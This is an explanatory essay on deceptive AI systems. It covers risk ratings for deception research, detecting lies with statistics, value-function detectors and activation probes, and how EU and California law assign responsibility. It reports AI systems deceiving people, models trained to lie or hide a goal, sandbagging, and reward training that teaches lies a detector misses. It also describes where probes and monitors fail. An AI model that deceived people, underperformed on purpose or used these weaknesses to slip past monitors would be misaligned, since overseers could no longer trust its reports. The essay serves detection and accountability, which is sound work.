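Dogra and colleagues built the lobbying system to study how models mislead without stating falsehoods. It drafts amendments to real bills from the US Congress. Each amendment is presented as serving the public but secretly benefits a particular company. A second model tries to guess the company, and the system rewrites the amendment when the guess is right. The system gets a 4 despite its research purpose, because a real lobbyist could use it as it stands and a law is hard to undo once passed.

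Solly gets the lowest score on everything because it needs legal bids, a fixed number of players and a rule for settling challenges. Starace and colleagues also count in its favour that its opponents had given informed consent. But consent is a feature of the experiment, and the scheme is supposed to measure what could happen if someone misused the system. A Texas hold'em program judged on the same grounds would also score level 1, despite the refunds at 888poker. Level 2, which covers recoverable harm to individuals in a bounded setting, fits the record better.

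Deception that nobody designed is a harder test for the scheme. Cicero and the Werewolf agent receive identical scores, as they should under a scheme based on capability, although only the Werewolf agent's developers wanted it to deceive. But scoring begins only after someone has recognised that a system deceives. Starace and colleagues concede that their scheme would not have flagged Cicero at the outset, because Meta was trying to build an honest negotiator. The safeguards would have come after Cicero had played its 40 games with unsuspecting people.

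Cicero's level 2 rating is also open to question. One of the conditions for moving a project from level 2 to level 3 is that deceptive behaviour "may emerge unpredictably within the system". Starace and colleagues leave Cicero at level 2 even though they say its deception emerged and nobody had anticipated it, which seems to meet the condition. The condition also makes the rating depend partly on how deception arises, although the scheme is meant to consider only risk. That may be sensible, since a developer who can't predict when a system will deceive can't easily confine it.

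The people who designed the scheme did all the ratings, and they acknowledge that others might score the same projects differently. They also rated a project of their own, a game character that works out what a player wants and then steers the player towards something else, mostly with true statements. They put it at level 2 because it depends heavily on its game, but they describe its design as "a template with no demonstrated defense".

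The first step would catch more cases like Cicero if evaluators asked whether a system will score higher when someone else believes something false, rather than whether the project sets out to build a deceptive system. They would flag systems for Diplomacy, price negotiation and customer retention before training began. The developers would then have to test the finished system for deception before letting it talk to anyone who hadn't agreed to the experiment.

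## Detection: does the origin of deception change how easily it is found?

Someone testing a finished system for deception may have access to its complete strategy, a record of its moves and messages, or the internal workings of its network. Each kind of access calls for a different method, and the origin of the deception affects some methods more than others.

### Counting bluffs

Anyone with a poker solver's strategy table can calculate the exact chance that a given bet is a bluff. For a pot-sized bet at equilibrium, the chance is one in three. If winning and losing hands are equally likely and the table shows the program betting all of them, half of its bets are bluffs.

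An observer without the table has to estimate the rate from bets after which the cards are shown. The number needed to tell one third from one half comes from a standard formula:

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the equilibrium rate of 1/3 and p₁ is the rate of 1/2 for a player who bets everything. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly accusing an equilibrium player to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a player who bets everything. The two square roots are 0.471 and 0.5, so

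n = (0.924 + 0.420)² / (1/6)² ≈ 65.

In 65 revealed bets, the equilibrium player would show about 22 bluffs and the other player about 32. The bettor's cards are revealed only after a call, and an equilibrium opponent calls a pot-sized bet half the time, so an observer would have to watch about 130 bets. The observer would need many more to detect a smaller difference, with about 400 revealed bets needed to distinguish a bluffing rate of one third from one of two fifths.

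The formula uses only two bluffing rates and two error risks, so the origin of the bluffs doesn't affect the result. A hand-written program, a solver and a reinforcement-learning agent that bluff equally often are equally easy to catch. The formula assumes a fixed bluffing rate, which is true of Pluribus but might not be for a program that keeps learning as it plays.

Knowing the bluffing rate does not tell an observer which bets are bluffs. Even with the whole table of rates, the best estimate is that a single pot-sized bet has a one in three chance of being a bluff, and the bluff works because of that uncertainty. To catch individual deceptions, an observer needs information beyond the bet itself.

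### Offers that are too good to be true

Diplomacy offers more evidence, because an observer can compare what a player proposes with what the board makes profitable. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector around Cicero's value function, the component that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. Their program converts a message into the moves it proposes, then calculates three quantities:

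- **Bait** is what the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept its side.
- **Switch** is what a recipient who accepted would lose if the sender broke its word.
- **Edge** is what the sender would gain if the recipient accepted and the sender followed its own plan.

A neural network uses these numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it. In one game, Italy falsely told France that it would move an army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this and lost Burgundy, then Marseilles, to Germany.

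The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages between human players, who had marked 80 of them as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies, a precision of 95%, though 20 flags are too few to estimate precision reliably. It missed the other 61 lies, including 41 from which the program could extract no proposed moves. When the team asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the messages instead, it flagged 45.5% of them. Fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct, hardly better than picking messages at random.

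The team also ran the detector on Meta's archive of games, which includes messages from both people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers who compared the promises with the submitted orders agreed with 73% of the flags. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report separate results for people and Cicero, so we can't tell from this test whether Cicero's broken promises are easier to detect than people's.

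The three quantities depend on the board and the proposal, so they would be the same for a human liar, Cicero, or the agents that Kramár and colleagues programmed by hand to break contracts. But the detector could not calculate them for Cicero's story about its girlfriend, because the story proposed no moves.

### How werewolves talk

Detecting deception from wording alone is harder. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese-language Werewolf played by 12 language models. It mainly compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles such as the seer, who has inspection results to talk about.

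Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more words expressing uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the word *tai* ("too") from their dictionary. One wolf had used it to call two matching reports too much of a coincidence.

After seeing a few labelled examples, five language models correctly identified the speaker's side from a single statement 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A conventional text classifier reached 88% at separating the wolf side from villagers. But the same type of classifier reached 90% at separating villagers from special roles on their own side, so it could apparently do well just by learning what each role talks about.

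The labels also record players' roles rather than whether they lied. As Cui and colleagues point out, a wolf can tell the truth and a villager can be mistaken. All the wolves were assigned their role, so the study can't show whether designed deception is easier or harder to detect than emergent deception.

The origin of deception could still affect how easily readers catch a lie, because training that rewards winning reinforces lies that work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, reward training moved hidden players towards accusations that the game record could not refute. If other training has the same effect, learned deception will be harder to detect from text than the imitated deception it developed from.

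### Probes

Researchers who can run a language model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They can use these numbers to train a simple classifier called a probe. They record activations for honest and deceptive responses, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deception and low for honesty. They flag any new response whose weighted sum is above a chosen threshold.

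The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector, because when most responses are honest, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 57% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 19% at a 1% rate.

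Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They then tested it on more realistic deception, such as a model hiding insider trading, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, which they describe in *Did you lie?* (2026). Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

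Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) applied the same kind of probe to the game *Among Us*. Language models played as five crewmates and two impostors, given the rules but no examples of how to deceive. The researchers then used probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty to detect deception in games played by Microsoft's Phi-4. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, measured against labels from another language model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that the AUROC stayed above 0.95 even when the probes were applied only to the deceptive statement, without the reasoning before it.

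However, the deception label in these games was closely correlated with being an impostor, so a probe that only distinguished impostors from crewmates would have scored almost as well.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the false answers with true ones from the normal assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes had an AUROC of 0.862. When they put both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, which is worse than chance. The probe had apparently relied on the difference between the prompts.

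They also wrote questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Nearly every earlier probe rated the obedient wrong answers as more truthful. This is a serious weakness in games, since a model playing a werewolf is following instructions when it lies. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that broke instructions, scored 0.976 on the character test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes a different precaution. It gives its probes the question and reply without the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to lie.

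### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers train most probes on instructed deception because they can produce as much of it as they want. If origin affects detection, these probes should be worse at detecting deception that nobody asked for.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested this in both directions on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about the fact. For instructed deception, the prompt also included an instruction to invent something or leave something out. For spontaneous deception, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the model had deceived. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive responses flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged.

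| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 93% |

Most of the gap between 98% and 89% comes from the spontaneous test being harder for both probes, so it is weak evidence that probes transfer better in one direction. Even the probe trained on spontaneous deception reached only 93% on that test. Training on the other kind of deception instead of the kind being tested lowered accuracy by 2 points on the instructed test and 4 points on the spontaneous one.

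Spontaneous deception may be harder to detect because it leaves subtler traces in the model, as Luikham suggests. Some of the judge's labels are probably also wrong, which would lower even a perfect probe's score. A human who checked a sample agreed with the judge on 85% of ratings for invention and 82% for omission. Luikham suggests that noisy labels could also have helped the spontaneous probe transfer, by making it rely less on features peculiar to one setting.

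The model also seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms whether or not it was told to deceive. Luikham calculated the direction in which the model's activations shift during each kind of deception. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, where identical directions would give 1 and chance would give about 0.01. Pushing activations away from the instructed direction turned 97% of a small set of spontaneous inventions into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions.

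The overlap has limits. When used to identify the type of deception, a probe trained on instructed deception correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of omissions.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., July 2026) found a much larger gap. The study used scenarios in which an assistant knows something embarrassing and a user asks about it. Its detectors appeared excellent overall, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But prompts that told the model to deceive produced about 91% of the deceptive test responses from the smaller model and 96% from the larger one.

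The researchers then separated the two kinds and compared each deceptive response with the truthful response to the same scenario. On instructed deception, the detector ranked the deceptive response higher in 90% to 100% of pairs. These are the corresponding scores on spontaneous deception:

| Detector trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
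| Responses written in advance | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the team had chosen for use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

Many of the lies the detector missed are subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not conclude that it is broken. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments have been safe. The assistant knows that explosives disguised as religious artefacts passed through its checkpoint. In its "deceptive" answer, it admits this in nearly the same words as in its truthful answer, and the detector gives both the same score. In another scenario, an assistant admits that a refugee shelter received 40% less food than promised, but invents a claim that it is meeting 82% of its commitments.

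Some of these responses may not be lies, but mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the detector correctly ranked every pair containing a real lie and guessed on the rest, a score of 0.72 would mean that only 44% of the pairs contained a real lie, and a score of 0.54 would mean only 8%.

Luikham's probe did much better, with an AUROC of 0.92 when moving from instructed to spontaneous deception, but the reason is less clear. Luikham did not pair responses from the same scenario, so the probe could have learned which scenarios lead the model to deceive. However, a probe that read only the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, scored just 0.60, which suggests that the scenario alone revealed little about whether the model would deceive. The lies in Luikham's scenarios were probably plainer, because the prompts targeted specific inventions and omissions, while the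 July study collected whatever its models said.

### Prompted and trained liars

Another way to vary origin is to train the lie into the model, so that it lies without being instructed to. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 such models from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine forms for the speaker. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, although its written reasoning shows that it has a belief about it.

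The team compared these models with models instructed or pressured to lie through prompts. The figures are median balanced accuracies, where 50% is chance level.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A language model that read the subject's reasoning scored 82% on the models trained to lie. The comparison favours this method because the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning.

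The Goldowsky-Dill probe's accuracy fell partly because its threshold was badly placed. Its AUROC on models trained to lie was 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers even though its accuracy was near chance.

The trained models also told different kinds of lies from the prompted ones, so the researchers ran a control. They prompted untrained models to tell the same lie as the gender models, using the instructions from which they had built those models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions did badly on this version too, so this kind of lie was hard to detect with either method, whatever its origin. But the follow-up probe reached 85% on it, which suggests that training made the lie harder for that probe to detect. This is the best evidence in these studies that origin matters in itself, but it rests on one behaviour and one detector.

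Later work found that better probes can detect most of these trained lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, including games of Among Us, and trained more complex probes that read several layers and many words at once. They tested the probes on seven models that the AI Security Institute had trained to lie and one that they had trained themselves. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths.

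Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. Much of the information that the earlier detectors missed was therefore easy to get from these models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. With a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The training history was the same in both cases, so the difference points to the model's state when it speaks. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal when it talks to free users, in which case its denial would be sincere.

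A detector is also useful only if people trust it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to work out which models were underperforming on purpose. Its probes correctly gave high deception scores to one such model, Cedar, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. This caution was reasonable, because the probes failed on another model, Oak.

### Subtlety or origin

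Spontaneous lies may escape detection because they are subtle rather than because they are uninstructed. A model told to deceive will often state a flat falsehood. A model that has a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so can leave something out or choose a softer word, and it may be only partly deceptive. If subtlety is the reason, an equally subtle instructed lie would be just as hard to detect.

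*Telling FIBS* provides evidence for this explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China. The models sometimes gave false answers without being told to lie, presumably because of their training. The probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers had kept only answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive or fully truthful, so the lies in this test were blatant even though they were uninstructed.

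Subtlety is partly linked to origin, though. If models that deceive without being instructed to usually do so by omission and softening, a detector tested on instructed lies will seem more accurate than it is, whatever the underlying cause. Developers would need to include spontaneous deception when they train and test their probes, and report those results separately. In the July study, the overall score was 0.98 even though the detector missed 98% of one model's spontaneous lies.

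The distinction between instructed and spontaneous deception also only roughly matches the distinction between designed and emergent deception. The person who instructs a model to lie may be a user acting against the developer's wishes. A model that gives a false political answer without being told to may be doing what its developer wanted. The AI Security Institute deliberately trained models to lie by having them imitate transcripts that researchers had prepared.

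The July study did examine deception learned through reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models with a reward that favoured lies their detector had missed. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of deceptive responses rose from 47% before this training to 74% after it, and the model learned to play down problems or change the subject. The result can't show whether lies learned through reward are harder to detect in general, because the training selected for lies that the detector would miss.

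The successive versions of Qwen3 that He and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner test, because their reward depended on winning and not on a detector. Researchers could apply the same probe to false accusations made before and after reward training, matched for how openly false they were.

A similar test could separate the effect of subtlety from that of instruction. KnownLieBench, the customer-service benchmark, presents the same cases with either a business goal or an explicit order to lie. Researchers could take each lie a model told when given only the business goal and insert the same words after the order to lie. They would also need an honest reply after each prompt, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. If the probe separated lies from honest replies equally well in both conditions, the wording would explain why these lies are harder to detect. If it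 still did worse without the order, origin would matter even for identical lies.

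## Accountability: what laws and legal arguments say about origin

A law can hold people responsible for what they intended, for what their system did, or for what they could have foreseen. If the law required intention, developers would be responsible for a deception they programmed, but not for the same deception if their system learned it against their wishes. A law based only on effects would treat both cases the same. A law based on foreseeability would hold developers responsible for learned deception if they had good reason to expect it, even if they did not want it.

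Responsibility also depends on a person's role. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A shop that runs a chatbot built on another company's model is usually a deployer. The customer who types questions into it is a user in the everyday sense.

### The EU ban on harmful deception

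Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some deceptive systems outright. Germany's regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
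4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, legislators added the words "or the effect" during drafting so that the ban would also cover systems whose makers did not mean to change behaviour.

The word "purposefully" could make intention a requirement again if it applied to "deceptive" as well as "manipulative". The most detailed official interpretation, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* from February 2025, does not apply the word to deceptive techniques. It treats them as a separate category, which covers presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people.

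The Commission also says the ban can apply to manipulation and deception that no human intended. A system may learn manipulation because its training data contain many examples of it, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. It may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance. The ban therefore covers imitated and learned deception as well as programmed deception. On learning to deceive, the Commission cites Ward's paper on defining deception and the survey by Park and colleagues.

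A chatbot that "incidentally" invents facts may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. But an unintended falsehood isn't always incidental. A model that lies because lying earned it reward does so for a reason, even if nobody wanted it to. Park and colleagues draw a similar line between a regular pattern and an accident.

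Under the fourth condition, the European Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. In one of its examples, a chatbot built to encourage healthy habits pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm. Because precautions matter, the test is less strict than the word "effect" suggests.

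The guidelines do not bind courts, and nobody has yet tested them in a published case under this ban. According to another article in the same Future of Privacy Forum series, regulators could enforce the bans from August 2025 but had announced no action by early 2026.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left the deception ban in Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The new bans cover a provider if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that the provider has not adequately guarded against. They cover a deployer only if it uses the system to generate such material. The deception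 ban has no similar limit for deployers, which suggests that a deployer can break it without meaning to deceive anyone.

### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, or to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of studying how people respond to deceptive stimuli. Such research is lawful under the Act even if the same system would break the ban as a consumer product.

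The exemption for work before release ends when the system goes on the market. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules, including informed consent from participants. Starace and colleagues accept that researchers need this freedom, but they call the result an "unstructured space" because the Act does not specify which safeguards should apply as a project becomes riskier. They propose their Deception Research Levels to fill this gap. The levels have no legal force, but four of their five dimensions (severity, reversibility, scale and vulnerability) are also among the factors the Commission uses to decide whether harm is significant.

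### Liability for what a product learns

The AI Act's ban restricts what companies may sell and use. Compensation for victims comes from other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

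The directive treats software as a product and does not require a victim to show that anyone was at fault. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release.

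The reason, according to the directive's preamble in the text published by the Council of the European Union, is that a company that makes a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways should be liable for any harm that follows. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release, but not if it comes from software still under their control. This defence would also fail if a model learned to deceive during training, because the behaviour was already there when the company released the model.

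Foreseeability also matters to another defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A developer could hardly claim that nobody knew language models can lie, but it might have a better argument about a particular hidden habit that the best available tests fail to reveal. Origin could then matter indirectly, because one probe did little better than chance on models trained to lie but much better on models prompted to lie. No court has ruled on this argument under the new directive.

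A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption. The preamble adds that victims do not have to explain how an AI system works internally, so they would not need a probe to make their case.

A larger obstacle is that the harm from deception is usually financial. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not impose liability for pure economic loss, which means losing money without suffering any of these harms. Someone who loses a pot or a refund to a machine's deception would therefore have to rely on other laws.

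### California's rule on deceiving the developer

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records as enacted on 29 September 2025, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One type of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

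The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in the California State Assembly's wording. In addition, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

If researchers tell a model to evade its monitor and it does, that is not an incident, because they designed the test to produce the behaviour. If the model hides its actions from the monitor during ordinary work inside the company, that may be an incident. The exception for designed tests also seems not to cover a test of coding skill in which the model unexpectedly deceives its monitor, since nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

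The exception doesn't depend on whether the deception was instructed or spontaneous, so it still applies when a safety test gives a model a reason to deceive without telling it to. The definition considers where the deception happened, whom it targeted and how much risk it revealed. It doesn't mention intention or how the model came to deceive.

The exception may leave out the best evidence that a model will deceive without instructions, since that evidence may come from a safety test. Some of it could still reach the state, because *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

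A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Because the duty is to report, a developer whose model has deceived it can still comply fully by reporting the incident on time.

### The responsibility gap

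These laws hold people responsible for some behaviour they did not intend. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can be unfair. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, so its makers and operators may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. In that case, it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

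This argument would make origin very important. The makers of a robot programmed to lay a false trail would be to blame if it misled someone, while the makers of a system that learned the same trick might not be.

One reply is that developers can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing each instance. A dog owner may know that a dog bites without knowing whom it will bite next. Meta's researchers reported in 2017 that their negotiation agents had learned to deceive, and Meta built filters against dishonest messages into Cicero. Cicero's developers couldn't have predicted the story about a girlfriend, but they knew that the language model invented personal details and had tried to make it do so less.

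The reply is persuasive for Cicero, but it depends on how broadly one describes the behaviour. Anyone can foresee that a language model might say something misleading. If that were enough, developers would be responsible for every falsehood their models produce, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The description has to be narrow enough for a developer to test for the behaviour and do something about it.

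Another reply is that liability can be strict, meaning that someone must pay for harm whether or not they were to blame. The Product Liability Directive takes this approach for the kinds of damage it covers. It can be fair to make a company that profits from an unpredictable product pay for its accidents, since otherwise the victim would bear the cost. But strict liability doesn't determine who deserves blame, so Matthias's problem remains for punishment and moral criticism.

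In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, as the law often judges people. Many laws depend on what a person intended, so a company might escape them by using a program that has no intentions. Under objective standards, a court can ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or treat an actor as intending the foreseeable results of its actions. Responsibility then falls on the people and companies that design and use the program.

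On this view, a company can't lower its obligations by replacing a salesperson with a chatbot, and a court doesn't need to decide whether a program has beliefs or meets Ward's test for intention. The objective standard of reasonable conduct depends heavily on the setting and on what people have agreed to, and much less on how the program learned to deceive. For example, bluffing is reasonable at a poker table, but lying at a refund desk is not.

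### Should every deceptive system count as high-risk?

Park and colleagues want regulation to begin before anyone is harmed. They propose treating every AI system capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", including single-purpose systems. High-risk systems would need risk assessment, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, transparency, robustness and information security. The proposal applies regardless of origin or intention, so it would cover Cicero even though Meta tried to make it honest.

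It would also cover Pluribus, which Park and colleagues list among their examples of deception. Taken literally, it would cover the short program Neller and Lanctot published for solving Kuhn poker, although human oversight of that program's bluffs would protect nobody.

The risk that deception learned in games will carry over to other settings, which a defender could cite, hardly applies to a table of betting probabilities. The category is also too broad for language models, because every capable one can deceive if told to. The label would therefore not distinguish a model that lies readily to customers from one that refuses.

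The AI Act classifies most high-risk systems by use, in areas such as employment, education and access to public services, so a poker program is not high-risk merely because it bluffs. The July 2026 amendment moved many of the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A narrower proposal would apply the extra duties to systems that gain from misleading people who have not agreed to be misled. It would exclude poker research with informed players but cover an AI sales agent paid by commission. It would do little about secret poker bots, since operators who already break a site's rules are unlikely to file a risk assessment.

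### A poker bot on a real-money site

Suppose a developer sells a poker bot, and a buyer runs it on a gambling site that bans bots. The developer is the provider, the buyer is the deployer, and the bot deceives the other players at the table.

The clearest rule against this is the site's contract with its players. The buyer has broken it, and the site can close the account and refund opponents. The AI Act's ban is harder to apply. Opponents who think they are facing a person may make decisions they would otherwise have avoided, but the European Commission requires the harm to each individual to be significant. The refunds at 888poker averaged about $89 per player, which is probably not significant for most of them. A player who lost their savings would have a stronger case.

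The Act exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a buyer who plays from home may still be covered. The opponents can't recover their losses under product liability law because those losses are purely economic.

The developer may also have a duty of disclosure. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It is debatable whether a program that only bets and folds "interacts" with its opponents under Article 50.

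This case leaves no moral responsibility gap. The buyer chose to pass a program off as a person, and the developer's share of the responsibility depends on what the program is for. A solver that helps people study has an honest use, but imitating human mouse clicks serves mainly to avoid detection. It makes no difference whether an equilibrium algorithm or reward training produced the bluffs, since the opponents had agreed to face bluffs.

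### Cicero among unsuspecting players

Meta both developed and deployed Cicero, which played 82 people in 2022. The AI Act's ban did not yet exist, so the legal question is what would happen if a company repeated the experiment in the EU today.

The company would probably rely on the exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption for work before release would be less certain to apply, because the games took place in a public league and might count as real-world testing. Even without an exemption, the ban would probably not apply, since losing a game of Diplomacy is not significant harm. For the same reason, the players would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive. However, the European Commission says exempt research should follow recognised ethical standards, and an ethics board could reasonably ask why the players had not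 consented to playing against a machine.

Meta's public claims raise a separate issue. Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that the system would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The players did not know they were playing Cicero, so they could not have relied on such claims during the games. The claims could have misled only people who read about the results.

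Meta's responsibility therefore differs from one deception to another. It deliberately hid that Cicero was a program, so it is fully responsible for players' false belief. It tried to prevent broken promises but knew that its filters were imperfect, so it is responsible for exposing people to foreseeable behaviour they had not agreed to. Meta also had the game records and could have counted broken promises before describing Cicero as largely honest. None of these judgements requires knowing whether the planner or the language model caused a particular falsehood.

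### A language model that lies to a customer

A shop uses a language model to handle refunds, and the model gives a customer a false reason for refusing a refund they are entitled to. The shop is the model's deployer, and a different company is its developer.

If the shop told the model to lie, the shop's objective is plain. If the shop told it only to avoid paying refunds, the lie was spontaneous, but the AI Act's ban can still apply because of the lie's effect. The ban is again difficult to apply because it requires significant harm. A refused refund on shoes would hardly qualify, but a false statement about a large debt might.

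Ordinary consumer law is more useful for small losses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices by traders, and the European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm. A practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision, such as whether to pursue a refund. The shop is the trader, so it can't avoid the rule by saying that a model wrote the message.

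In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was for negligence, so the passenger did not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead him.

The developer has duties too. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build safeguards against foreseeable deception that could cause significant harm, and to prohibit banned uses in their contracts. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. A provider may not know how each customer uses its model, but it should act if it learns of misuse.

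How to divide the blame beyond these duties is a matter of argument. The customer is not at fault for believing the answer. A shop that orders a lie deserves most of the blame, although a developer could have trained the model to refuse. If the shop supplied only a business goal, blame depends partly on published test results. On KnownLieBench, some models given such a goal lied often and others hardly ever. Once results like these are public, a developer can't easily call the lying unforeseeable, and a shop that picks a model without checking them has been careless.

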